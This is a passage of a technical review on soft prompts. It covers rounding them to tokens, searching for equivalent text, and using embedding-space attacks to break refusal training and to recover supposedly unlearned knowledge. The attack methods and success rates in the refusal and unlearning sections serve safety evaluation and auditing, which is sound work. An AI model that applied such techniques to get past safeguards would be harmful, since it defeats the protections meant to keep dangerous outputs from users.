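These experiments point to three causes of rounding loss, which a standard approximation helps to separate. Let δᵢ be the movement from the i-th soft token to its nearest real token. At a trained minimum the gradient is zero, so for small movements the loss rises by about

½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ δᵢ + Σ_{i<j} δᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

The matrices H contain the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how sharply it curves. Real rounding movements are often too large for the formula to be accurate, but it still shows which factors matter.

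The distance each soft token moves is the size of δᵢ, and in this approximation doubling every distance quadruples the loss. Soft tokens end up far from real ones because ordinary training does nothing to keep them close. Part of that distance can be harmless, because many models rescale their input vectors, so a vector several times as long as a token's may act much like the token itself. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2), and a soft token is at (4, 0). The soft token points in the same direction as the first token, but it is 3.0 away from it and only 2.2 from the second, so the straight-line rule picks the second. Comparing angles avoids this mistake, but it did not make rounding work for the soft prompts of Pape and colleagues or of Zhang and colleagues, so a poor choice of rule isn't the main problem there.

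Hᵢᵢ captures sharp changes in the loss. The clearest evidence that these matter comes from Li and colleagues, whose attack vectors stayed in the regions of the original tokens but lost their effect when moved back to those tokens. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. If each of a vector's 4,096 numbers moves by 0.005 in whichever direction helps the attack, a score that depends equally on all of them changes about 20 times as much as it would if a single number moved by 1. The vector moves only 0.32 in total, about a quarter of the length of a typical token vector in R1-Llama.

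The number of positions matters because each soft token adds its own error, and the second sum contains the interactions between these errors. Errors at different positions can add up or cancel out, which is why only one of the two-token soft prompts in the toy model still works after rounding. Rounding the pair at (0.7, 0.5) produces the same error, (0.3, −0.5), at both positions, so the average is off by the same amount. Rounding the other pair produces the errors (−0.2, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1), whose vertical parts cancel, so the average is off by only 0.2. Rounding each position separately ignores these interactions.

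The evidence on accumulation is the weakest of the three. Zhang and colleagues found that rounding failed completely with a single soft token, so it can fail without accumulation. When they used ten soft tokens and rounded during training, the loss recovered faster after each rounding but still jumped substantially at the next one. A direct test would be to round one position at a time, leaving the others free, and compare the sum of the increases in loss with the increase from rounding all positions together.

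### One text out of many

A rounding experiment tests a single text, and if that text fails, the failure says almost nothing about all the others.

In the work of Pape and colleagues, the soft prompt had learned to imitate a written instruction, so a text with the desired effect already existed. Rounding still returned mostly random tokens. When Pape and colleagues instead searched over real tokens for a text that reproduced the soft prompt's outputs, they found fragments such as "pirate accent". In Akar's experiments, rounding left no German replies at all, although asking for German would presumably have worked. Both cases have a large rounding loss but no existence gap for the general behavior.

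A soft prompt's result does not always show the limit of what text can do. Castillo and colleagues describe their soft-prompt attack as an upper bound on attacks made of tokens, but their results on ordinary models contradict this. They had a language model propose written suffixes and keep the ones that lowered the concept score. When the models were steered by an instruction in the prompt, these suffixes left 26% of the score in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19% in SmolLM3-3B, while four free soft tokens left 45% and 34%.

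The two attacks weren't tested under equal conditions. The search for suffixes used the test instructions, whereas the soft tokens were tested on instructions that weren't used to train them. The suffixes could also be longer than four tokens. A bound from four soft tokens would apply only to texts of four tokens, and only if the optimizer had found the best vectors.

On Mancelle-3B, the written suffixes left 92% of the concept score. In a second attack, a language model trained to write 64-token suffixes defeated the steering for 2 of 37 concepts. These searches are better evidence than the rounding test that text can do little to counteract steering on this model, because they tried many texts that no soft prompt would have rounded to.

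## Searching for real text with the same effect

Testing thousands of texts, or working toward real tokens from the start, works better than rounding a finished soft prompt. When these methods fail, it is usually unclear whether a working text exists. Some experiments avoid this problem by recording a real prompt's effect on the model and then searching for a text that reproduces it. The original prompt is a working text, so every failure counts toward the search gap.

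### Rounding at every step

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ that makes rounding part of the optimization. It keeps a soft prompt P, which starts from the vectors of random real tokens, and repeats three steps:

1. Round every vector of P to the nearest token's vector, which gives a hard prompt P′.
2. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient g of the loss at that point.
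3. Apply this gradient to the soft prompt instead of the rounded one: P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.

At the end, PEZ rounds P once more and returns the result. PEZ always computes the loss on real tokens, while small changes accumulate in P until one of its vectors crosses into another token's region.

The toy model with four tokens shows why the soft copy matters. Suppose the text has two tokens, starting at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the loss is the squared distance between their average and the target (0.7, 0.5). The average is (0, 0), so the gradient for each token is (−0.7, −0.5), and a step of size 0.1 adds (0.07, 0.05) to both vectors of P. The rounded text, and therefore the gradient, stays the same for eight steps. After the ninth, the second vector is at (−0.37, 0.45), which is nearest to (0, 1), so the text becomes (1, 0), (0, 1), which works. A method that continued from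 the rounded vectors would move the second vector to (−0.93, 0.05), round it back to (−1, 0), and make no progress.

Wen and colleagues point out that earlier methods could get stuck in this way when tokens lie far apart. To avoid this, their optimizer keeps a continuous copy of the values it rounds, a technique they took from research on neural networks with binary weights.

PEZ can still fail on an easy problem. If it starts from two copies of (1, 0), both vectors get the same gradient and change tokens together, so the text alternates between two copies of (1, 0) and two copies of (0, 1), and neither works. (In a real transformer, the two positions would normally get different gradients.) Token-swapping searches such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) use the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, run the model on a sample of them, and keep the best, without maintaining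 a soft copy. They need only one swap to solve the problem from two copies of (1, 0).

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on images as well as on language tasks. For each picture, they searched for eight tokens that scored well as a description under CLIP, a network that rates how well a text matches an image. They gave these tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion and used another CLIP model to compare the new picture with the original. On pictures from the LAION collection, the average similarity was 0.697 for PEZ and 0.408 for eight soft tokens.

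The soft tokens did worse even though the generator and the first CLIP model share a text encoder. Presumably training had fitted the soft tokens to details of the CLIP score that don't affect the generator. So free vectors may lose their advantage when the training loss is only a stand-in for the real goal.

### Recovering the prompt behind an output

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, tested whether a search can recover the exact prompt that produced an output. They drew random sequences of one to ten tokens, 1,000 of each length, and ran them through TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million weights trained on children's stories. They then searched for each input using the logits, the model's raw scores for all 50,257 possible next tokens.

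In practice only one input fits such a target. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, and Skapars and colleagues never found a wrong input that reproduced the logits. In a second version of the test, the search received 25 tokens of output text and no scores. The table shows the share of inputs that each method recovered exactly.

| Method | What it searches over | From the logits of one output token | From 25 tokens of output text |
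|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Mixtures of token vectors | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| Embedding search | Free vectors | 24.6% | not reported |
| PIA | Free vectors, then token swaps | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | Free vectors, rounded at every step | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | Token swaps | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | Token swaps from left to right | 10.1% | 1.6% |

Skapars and colleagues ran GCG and ARCA for about as much computing time as their own method, SODA. A working text existed in every case, but GCG failed to find it 88% of the time.

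Embedding search, which is ordinary gradient descent on free vectors, did better than PEZ, possibly because PEZ computes its gradient at the rounded prompt but applies it to the soft prompt. If the soft prompt has moved far from the tokens it rounds to, that gradient may point the wrong way.

Plain gradient descent on vectors recovered a quarter of the inputs, and short inputs probably account for much of this. TinyStories-33M computes its logits from a final state of 768 numbers, so matching the logits imposes about 768 conditions. One free vector also has 768 numbers, so there should be few false solutions. Ten vectors have 7,680 numbers and can probably match the logits in many ways unrelated to the original tokens.

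SODA represents each position as a weighted mixture of all token vectors, so its soft tokens stay within the convex hull of the embedding table. The optimizer adjusts one number per vocabulary token, and softmax turns these numbers into weights. After every step, the method shrinks the numbers by a tenth, takes the token with the largest weight at each position, and checks whether the resulting hard prompt gives the right logits. Every 50 steps it clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and every 1,500 steps it restarts from random numbers.

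The mixtures alone don't explain the improvement. Without the shrinking, the resets and one further change to the optimizer, SODA recovered 23.4% of the inputs, about the same as embedding search. Removing only the shrinking lowered the recovery rate to 20.0%, and removing only the resets lowered it to 44.2%. Since changes to the optimizer more than tripled the recovery rate without changing the set of possible prompts, a low success rate from one search method is weak evidence about what text can do.

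Even SODA fails more often as inputs get longer. On TinyStories-33M, it recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs, 66.0% of those with eight tokens and 13.6% of those with ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, whose vocabulary is three times as large, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none of those with ten. Model size mattered less than input length and vocabulary size. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, was easier to invert than a Qwen model a third of its size. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. SODA recovered 95.7% of short excerpts from children's stories of the kind the model was trained on, and 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments. But no method fully recovered any message from a set of realistic ones of 15 to 24 tokens.

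The low figures for output text count only recoveries of the original prompt. Many prompts can lead to the same 25 tokens, so a method that recovers 3.6% of the original prompts may find prompts that produce many more of the outputs. The comparison does show how much the logits help. For inputs of one to three tokens, SODA's success rate after 1,000 steps was 0.7% when given only the next token and 91.8% when also given the 100 highest scores.

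Testing a search on outputs whose inputs are known measures how often it misses, and Skapars and colleagues propose using this miss rate to interpret failures. The search method SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. They argue that if SODA fails on a new output, one can be 90% confident that no four-token input produced it.

When a four-token input exists, the search finds it 90% of the time. The probability that one exists after a failed search also depends on how likely it was before the search. If that probability was 50%, failure lowers it to about 9%. If it was 90%, failure lowers it only to 47%. Both results assume a 10% miss rate, which comes from random inputs and may be quite different for the prompt someone is looking for.

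### Soft and hard prompts for the same target

Melamed, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *PROPANE*, a paper that they later retitled *Prompts have evil twins*, used both soft and hard prompts to imitate the same original. They took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of requests for chat models, and had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. The search saw only the replies and looked for a prompt that made them as probable as possible. The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average over replies of

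ln P(reply | original prompt) − ln P(reply | new prompt)

The divergence is zero if the two prompts give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. One original prompt was "Suggest an interesting book to read." Given some of the replies, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt had asked for an inspiring book about starting a business. The divergence of this guess was 27.4, so a typical reply was about 800 billion times less probable under the guess than under the original. GCG started from the guess and reduced the divergence to 2.5, which made a typical reply only about 12 times less probable than under the original. The text it found was mostly nonsense around the words "suggest an interesting" and "book".

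Over all 100 instructions, the soft prompt came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 99% of cases. It came closer than GCG in every case when GCG started at random, and in 94% of cases when GCG started from GPT-4's guess.

The original instruction is a short sentence of real text, and its divergence is exactly zero. These results therefore don't show that free vectors can do anything here that text cannot. The soft prompts had lower divergence than the hard prompts because gradient descent on vectors was better than GCG at getting close to the target.

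None of the 100 soft prompts reached a divergence of zero either, although a soft prompt of the same length as the original can do so by copying the original's token vectors. This is partly because each one was fitted to a limited sample of replies. When Melamed and colleagues increased the number of replies in a test with another model, the soft prompt's divergence fell toward zero.

GCG came much closer for some texts than for others. For a question about the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God", GPT-4's guesses already contained the phrase, and the best search ended at 0.6. The best results were 17.7 for the statement "I started eating healthier." and 17.4 for a long question about a database. A starting text with the right content seems to matter more than anything the search does afterwards. GCG did about as well from a random start as GPT-4's guesses did before any search.

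The prompts that GCG finds look like nonsense but behave much like the original prompts, so Melamed and colleagues call them evil twins. The twins also depend less on word order than the originals do. In models from the Pythia family, shuffling the tokens changed the replies more for the original than for its twin in at least 99% of pairs. Melamed and colleagues suspect that a twin's effect comes mostly from the mere presence of a few particular tokens.

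Twins also work to some extent in other models. Those found on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights had an average divergence of 18.0 on the smallest model, compared with 13.3 for twins found on the smallest model. Twins found on the smallest model transferred less well, with a divergence of 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-weight model, compared with 19.7 for twins found on that model. A soft prompt, by contrast, can't be used in another model if the input vectors have a different length.

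### Putting a soft prompt into words

A search over tokens doesn't require interpreting the soft prompt. Another approach is to train a model to take the soft prompt's vectors as input and describe the prompt's task in ordinary language.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, built such a translator from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They needed many soft prompts with known meanings, so they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of 635 language tasks that come with written instructions. They trained the translator on the soft prompts and instructions from 539 of these tasks, plus ten paraphrases of each instruction, and tested it on the other 96.

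To test whether a translation captured the task, Kongsomjit and colleagues used it as a prompt. They sampled ten translations per soft prompt, picked the one that worked best on the task's training examples, and scored the model's answers on new examples by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The soft prompts averaged 0.7 and the translations 0.22, so the translations kept about 32% of the performance. An earlier method, InSPEcT, which inserts the soft prompt's activations into a request for a description, kept 13%.

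The original instructions do hardly better than the translations. The original instructions scored 0.24 on the training tasks, and a quarter of the translations for the test tasks matched or beat the instructions people had written. The translations therefore come close to ordinary instructions, and the 32% mostly reflects the gap between an ordinary instruction and a trained soft prompt.

The scoring rule probably accounts for part of that distance. If the correct answer is "A" and the model writes "The correct answer is A", the usual overlap score is only 0.33, because four of the five words are extra. A soft prompt learns the expected format from up to 450 examples, whereas a short description may not specify it. A text prompt could also include some of those examples, but Kongsomjit and colleagues did not compare the soft prompt with one that did.

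Their translator can also be confidently wrong. Given a soft prompt for rating film reviews on a five-step scale, it described a task of sorting messages into invitations, requests to repost and information. For other soft prompts, it named the right categories. A second translator, trained only to list the categories of a classification task, identified 80% of the categories in new tasks, sometimes even when the model classified fewer than half of the examples correctly with the soft prompt.

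Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what a task is but not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it. Its training texts never contained that information. A fluent translation is better evidence about a soft prompt than the prompt's nearest tokens, since the team checked the translations by using them. But the translation can leave out whatever makes the soft prompt work better than an instruction.

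### A soft prompt against written instructions

In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference between vectors and words. They used a student model and a teacher, which is the same model after further training by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They froze the student and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on 28,946 correct solutions by the teacher. This prompt raised the student's average score on mathematics problems from 76.5% to 89.7%, almost the teacher's 90.2%.

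The test of what the soft prompt had changed used answers to 100 new problems from the teacher, the student and the student with the prompt. Each model read the same answers, and its probabilities for the next token were compared with the teacher's at every position. The soft prompt reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by 86.8%. Written instructions to check the work reduced it by at most 2.1%, and raising the model's reasoning-effort setting did not reduce it.

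They chose those instructions because the soft prompt makes question marks, "But" and "Check" more probable, and paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus" less probable. The student then outputs text questioning an intermediate result that it would otherwise have stated before moving on. Rounding each vector to its nearest token would not have revealed this, because across six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to the token they started from.

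Zhang and colleagues conclude that the soft prompt has not learned a message that anyone could put into words. But the experiment shows only that a few plain requests to check the work don't have the same effect, so other text still might.

The comparison strongly favored the soft prompt. It had 737,280 adjustable numbers and nearly 29,000 sample solutions to fit, while the instructions were written from a general idea of what the prompt does and were not optimized against the teacher's probabilities. In the experiment of Melamed and colleagues, GPT-4's guesses did worse than soft prompts almost every time, although an equally good text existed for every target. A handful of written attempts would probably do worse here too, even if a suitable text exists.

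The measure also favors a prompt based on the teacher's solutions. The divergence counts every habit of wording, such as where the teacher starts a new paragraph. An instruction to verify the work doesn't convey those habits, but including the teacher's worked solutions in the prompt would show them directly. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can shift a model's behavior much as a steering vector does, so worked solutions are more promising than a command.

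A fair test would optimize the text to a similar degree. It could fill several thousand tokens with the teacher's solutions, choosing the set that brings the student closest to the teacher, and then refine the text with a token search. If the best text found this way closed 5% of the divergence, that would be good evidence that real tokens can't easily produce this behavior. If it closed 60%, the 2.1% result would mostly reflect the choice of instructions.

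Comparing the number of problems solved would also help, since the student could learn to check its work without adopting the teacher's phrasing. In a separate series of runs on the same pair of models, a soft prompt of two vectors recovered 51% of the gain in accuracy, eight vectors recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%, so most of the gain clearly does not require the full 256. These results do not show how long a text with the same effect would have to be.

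### Estimating what text can reach

Other work measures how many outputs text prompts can produce, without comparing these prompts to soft prompts. Bhargava and colleagues use a set of examples that each pair a starting text with a target output. They call a model k–ε controllable on that set if prompts of at most k tokens can produce the target output for all but a fraction ε of the examples. Their 97% success rate on Wikipedia passages corresponds to k = 10 and ε ≤ 0.03.

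The true ε could be smaller, because more computing time or a better method can make a failed search succeed but cannot undo a success. The outputs reached so far are therefore a lower bound on the reachable set.

The TinyStories-33M results show how loose such a bound can be. Every set of logits in the test came from a real prompt, so all were reachable. Someone who used GCG and counted its failures as unreachable would have put the reachable share at 11.8%.

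*GenCtrl* replaces the search with random sampling, which allows a guarantee in the other direction. The user first chooses a distribution of prompts and a property to measure, such as how formal the model's text is on a scale from 0 to 1. The toolkit divides the scale into N bins, draws m prompts, and records which bins the outputs fall into. If a random prompt lands in some bin with probability p or more, all m prompts miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such bin is at most N times this. To keep it below δ, it is enough to draw

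m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

prompts, and never fewer than N. With ten bins, a 5% risk of error and p = 0.01, this comes to 528 prompts. The guarantee needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and it holds for any model.

A second theorem concerns the controllable set, which contains the bins that the prompts reach from nearly every starting text, for example from 90% of them. The toolkit estimates this set by sampling several starting texts and keeping only the bins it reached from all of them.

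GenCtrl applies these estimates to tasks that look easy. In one, three models with three to four billion weights had to write a story of a given formality. After each attempt, the model received feedback in a fixed template, giving the formality of its text and the target formality. With a plain request, none of the three covered the whole scale within five attempts. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth attempt, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Models often overshot the target, even though the feedback included both numbers.

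Results also depended on the task and the size of the model. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate at writing strings of a given length, but poor at matching a given formality. In the Qwen family, larger models covered more of the formality scale. Yet after a plain request, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The developers conclude that models are seldom controllable on simple tasks.

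That conclusion applies only to the prompts they sampled. In the formality task, the requests came from a template in which only a number between 0 and 1 varied. Adding five examples to the template made two of the models fully controllable. The developers state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of prompts.

The guarantee also does not cover anything that a random prompt produces with probability below p. This is reasonable for ordinary users, who will rarely enter a one-in-a-million prompt, but it does not protect against someone who searches for one. In the example with ten bins, covering outputs with a probability of one in a million would take about 5.3 million samples. If only one text of ten tokens triggers a behavior, the probability of drawing it at random is about 10⁻⁴⁷, and the formula requires more samples than there are texts of that length.

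Another prompt may therefore easily reach a bin that GenCtrl reports as missing. GenCtrl's developers checked by hand that the extreme formality scores of 0 and 1 are attainable.

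## What soft prompts show about refusal training, unlearning and hidden abilities

Safety training can make a model refuse a request, such as one for instructions on breaking into a computer network, without removing its ability to answer. An evaluator who can only send text may never find a prompt that gets the answer, so some researchers search with soft prompts, which are much faster to optimize. These searches nearly always produce the forbidden output. But a soft prompt can either bring out something stored in the weights or supply the text itself, and the output alone doesn't show which happened.

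### Why auditors use soft prompts

The problem is most serious for unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified information, such as private data or a copyrighted book. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the goal as a model that no longer memorizes the specified data but keeps all its other knowledge. Training a new model from scratch without the data would be ideal, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that this takes too much computation for modern language models, so developers change the existing model instead. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the data to be forgotten. Gradient difference also lowers the loss on data the model should keep. Other methods train the model to say that it doesn't know.

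After unlearning, a wrong answer can mean that the information is gone or only that the model no longer gives it when asked directly. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues) cites earlier work that recovered supposedly deleted information by rephrasing the question or by training the model further on unrelated data. The unrelated data couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

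Soft prompts seem like a good tool for auditing a model because they leave the weights unchanged and can represent every hard prompt of the same length. If even a well-optimized soft prompt could not recover a fact, that would be better evidence of deletion than any number of questions the model failed to answer.

### Refusal training

Schwinn and colleagues first used embedding-space attacks on refusal training. They tested chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral with seven or eight billion weights. They also tested two models with circuit breaking, a defense that trains a model to disrupt the internal activations behind harmful replies. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench benchmark.

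The attacks placed soft tokens after each request and optimized them to make the model start its reply with an affirmative phrase. An individual attack trains a separate soft prompt for each request, while a universal attack trains one for many requests. Optimization took 200 steps, or 2,000 for the models with circuit breaking. The model wrote a reply at 20 points during optimization, and a judge model decided whether each reply was harmful. The attack counted as successful on a request if any of the 20 replies was harmful.

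By this cumulative measure, individual attacks succeeded on every request in all the smaller models and in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. An attack on the smaller models took a little over a second on average, compared with 4 to 37 minutes for searches over text.

One soft token was usually enough. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different set of requests, a single soft token succeeded on 99.4% of requests in Vicuna and on all of them in the other models. Adding more soft tokens made individual attacks on Llama 2 more successful but lowered the success rate of universal attacks on Vicuna from 87.1% to 71.2%.

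A cumulative score makes an attack look more reliable than it is. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 14% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. In an example from the earlier version, the success rate rose from 68.5% to 100% when every attempt counted rather than only the first reply with the desired opening. The cumulative score is still a reasonable measure of the danger from someone who owns a copy of the model, since that person can read all 20 replies and keep the best.

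Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, needed only 8.8 optimization steps on average to make Llama 2 begin every reply as they wanted. Some of the replies then got stuck repeating one phrase. In their later paper, replies under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary replies, meaning they were more predictable to a language model. They take this as a sign of good text quality, although repetitive text is also predictable. They did not check whether the replies were factually correct.

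Schwinn and colleagues also trained a universal soft prompt on half of HarmBench and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests with Llama 2, 97.5% with a Mistral model trained with circuit breaking, and 96.25% with a Llama 3 model trained the same way. The soft prompt was not trained on these requests, so it could not have contained the answers to them. The content of the replies must have come from the models, which means that refusal training had left most of their ability to answer in place.

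Fine-tuning Llama 2's weights on harmful examples for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8%. A universal soft prompt matched that rate after nine steps, without training on any harmful replies.

Text prompts can also bring out some of this ability. Rounding the soft prompts to real tokens did not produce effective attacks, but Schwinn and colleagues put a universal soft prompt into Llama 2 and asked the model to write text prompts that would get past its own refusals. With 200 attempts for each new request, it wrote a working prompt for 43.6% of the requests, so text was enough for at least those. Without the soft prompt, the model generally declined to write any such prompts.

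### Recovering deleted facts

To test unlearning, Schwinn and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, and an affirmative opening for each question that did not give the answer away. They used only these openings as targets when optimizing the soft prompts. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right keyword.

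| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one reply | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one reply | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt, last layer only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt and random samples | 38.2% |

The result marked "all layers" also uses tokens decoded from the activations of intermediate layers, in case an earlier layer held an answer that later layers suppressed. The first 16 layers contributed no correct answers.

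The unlearned model under attack answered almost as many questions as the original, but it had 20 attempts per question, each with several layers to read from, while the original gave only one reply. Taking 100 random samples from the unlearned model without a soft prompt raised its score from 3.6% to 27.8%, so much of the recovery may come from repeated attempts. To measure what the soft prompt adds, the original model would need the same number of attempts with and without an attack.

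Repeated attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. If a question has ten equally plausible answers, 20 independent guesses include the right one 88% of the time. Testing a model that had never seen any text about Harry Potter would show how many of the correct answers were guesses, but the experiment didn't include one.

Smaller and more general soft prompts recovered more answers. Prompts fitted to individual questions recovered answers to 25.5% of the questions with one vector and 20% with 20 vectors. Universal prompts, fitted to many questions at once, recovered 30.9% and 25.5%. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that a large soft prompt fitted to one question is so closely tuned to producing the opening of the reply that it harms the rest. A universal prompt trained on a quarter of the questions still recovered answers to 28.6% of the others.

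Another test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Llama 2 was trained on these authors, and then gradient ascent or gradient difference was used to remove 1% of the material. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer. Soft prompts trained only to produce "Sure, the answer is" raised this score from 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.53 after gradient ascent, and from 0.26 to between 0.51 and 0.54 after gradient difference. On questions left out of the attack's training, the score reached 0.52.

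These scores are harder to interpret than the keyword results. Suppose the correct answer is "She writes in the genre of historical fiction" and the model replies "She writes in the genre of science fiction." Seven of the eight words match, but the genre is wrong. A soft prompt could raise the score by making a damaged model write fluent sentences that repeat the wording of the question. Running the same attack on a copy of Llama 2 that had never been trained on facts about the authors would show how much overlap the attack produces without any knowledge of them.

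In a third experiment, Schwinn and colleagues tried to extract text that Llama 3 8B had seen in its original training. They took pairs of neighboring sentences from the first Harry Potter book and trained a universal soft prompt on 527 of them, with the second sentence of each pair as the target. On 100 new pairs, the soft prompt raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.11 to 0.22. It can't have contained the new sentences, but it may have learned the book's style and common names from the 527 targets. Running the same test on recent fan fiction, which the model had not seen, would separate the effect of style from that of memory.

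### A test that every model fails

Chen and colleagues asked whether soft prompts can be used to distinguish an unlearned model from one that still has the information. They proposed an audit that measures how many soft tokens it takes to make a model produce a particular complete answer to a question. If unlearning worked, the model should need more soft tokens after unlearning than before.

They started with one soft token after the question and trained it for up to 3,000 steps. If the model still did not produce the answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. They ran each question five times. On TOFU, the average number of soft tokens was nearly the same for every model:

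| Model's history | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

Llama 2, in the first row, came out before TOFU and can't have learned about the invented authors, yet it produced the answers as easily as the model trained on them. This audit would therefore give the same result even if all seven unlearning methods had worked perfectly, so the similar results in the last two rows don't show that the methods failed.

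None of the differences between models was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the models are equal. The smallest p-value was 0.509, for a difference of 0.45 soft tokens. Combined with the standard deviations that Chen and colleagues report, these figures imply roughly 46 observations per model, so their test would usually miss a real difference smaller than about 1.3 soft tokens. More convincingly, when they allowed 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer, so the averages near three partly reflected how quickly the optimizer worked.

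The Harry Potter comparison is less informative. The unlearned Llama 2 needed between 4.12 and 6.50 soft tokens on average, depending on the question format, compared with 5.61 for an ordinary Llama 3. These are different models, and Llama 3 was presumably trained on a lot of text about Harry Potter, so the comparison does not show how many soft tokens a model without that information would need.

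Chen and colleagues used a single soft token, with no question, to make a model produce random strings of 150 characters, which it could not have stored in training. With ten soft tokens, they forced more than 400 characters. They tested five strings at each length and found a working soft prompt for all five, though some searches had to be restarted from different random numbers. Their computing budget kept them from testing more tokens or longer strings, so longer strings may also be possible.

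The capacity of a vector explains these results. Suppose an answer has a cross-entropy of 100 bits for a model that has never seen it and 10 bits for a model that remembers it. The cramming experiments got thousands of bits out of a single vector, so one vector can supply either amount. The 90-bit difference between the two models is too small to change the number of soft tokens needed.

A test result is evidence only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has kept some information after a successful attack are

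odds before the test × P(success | kept) / P(success | not kept)

If the attack always succeeds in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If another attack gets the right answer from 30% of models that have kept a fact and from 3% of those that never had it, a success multiplies the odds by ten, raising a probability of 50% to 91%. The second attack is much more useful for an audit, even though it succeeds far less often.

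### How far the objection reaches

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues say that soft token attacks are inadequate for auditing unlearning. In the published abstract, they say only that these attacks can be inadequate in a "strong auditor setting". This narrower claim matters for the results of Schwinn and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues trained their soft prompts on the full answer, while Schwinn and colleagues trained theirs on openings that didn't contain it.

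A soft prompt depends on the model's weights, the question, the target and some random numbers. If the target and the random numbers contain no information about the answer, the optimizer can't put any into the prompt except what it gets from the weights. In information-theoretic terms, with answer A, question Q, weights W and reply R,

I(A; R | Q) ≤ I(A; W | Q)

The left side is the information the reply gives about the answer once the question is known, and the right side is the information in the weights. The ability to force random strings doesn't help here, because the optimizer never receives the string it would have to force.

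Schwinn and colleagues use the correct answers only in scoring, where they count a question as recovered if any attempt contains the right keyword. If each guess has probability g of being right, the probability that at least one of N guesses is right is at most N × g. Guesses that are right 1% of the time could therefore produce a score of up to 20% in 20 attempts. This leaves their unlearning results open to the objection that the model guessed luckily, though not to the objection that the soft prompt supplied the answers.

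Results from text prompts support the conclusion that the Harry Potter model retained information it was meant to unlearn. Chen and colleagues report that the same model revealed all the supposedly deleted information when they rephrased questions by hand in the chat format. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) also extracted knowledge of the books by adding optimized text to the end of prompts, even from models that had passed as successfully unlearned. Real tokens can therefore elicit much of this information, so the attack with free vectors was not exploiting an existence gap.

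The TOFU result lacks this support. Word-overlap scores rose by about the same amount for both unlearning methods, which could reflect either recovered facts or restored fluency. Chen and colleagues tested a model that had never seen TOFU, but they didn't use openings without answers, so we can't infer how such a model would have scored in Schwinn and colleagues' experiment.

### Designing a better audit

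An auditor should keep the answer out of the training target, whether the prompt is soft or hard. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that both fine-tuning attacks and input-prompt attacks can add new information to an unlearned model. It proposes that evaluations add as little information as possible and match how people will use the model. Restricting the search to real tokens reduces the problem but does not remove it, because 20 tokens chosen from the Llama 3 vocabulary can supply about 340 bits, more than enough to specify a name.

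Chen and colleagues suggest that token searches such as GCG may suit audits better because they are weaker. Researchers usually use them to force only the beginning of a reply, and it isn't clear that this would be enough to bring out a particular deleted passage. Asking questions in other languages is simpler and requires no optimization. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, and a translated question doesn't contain the answer.

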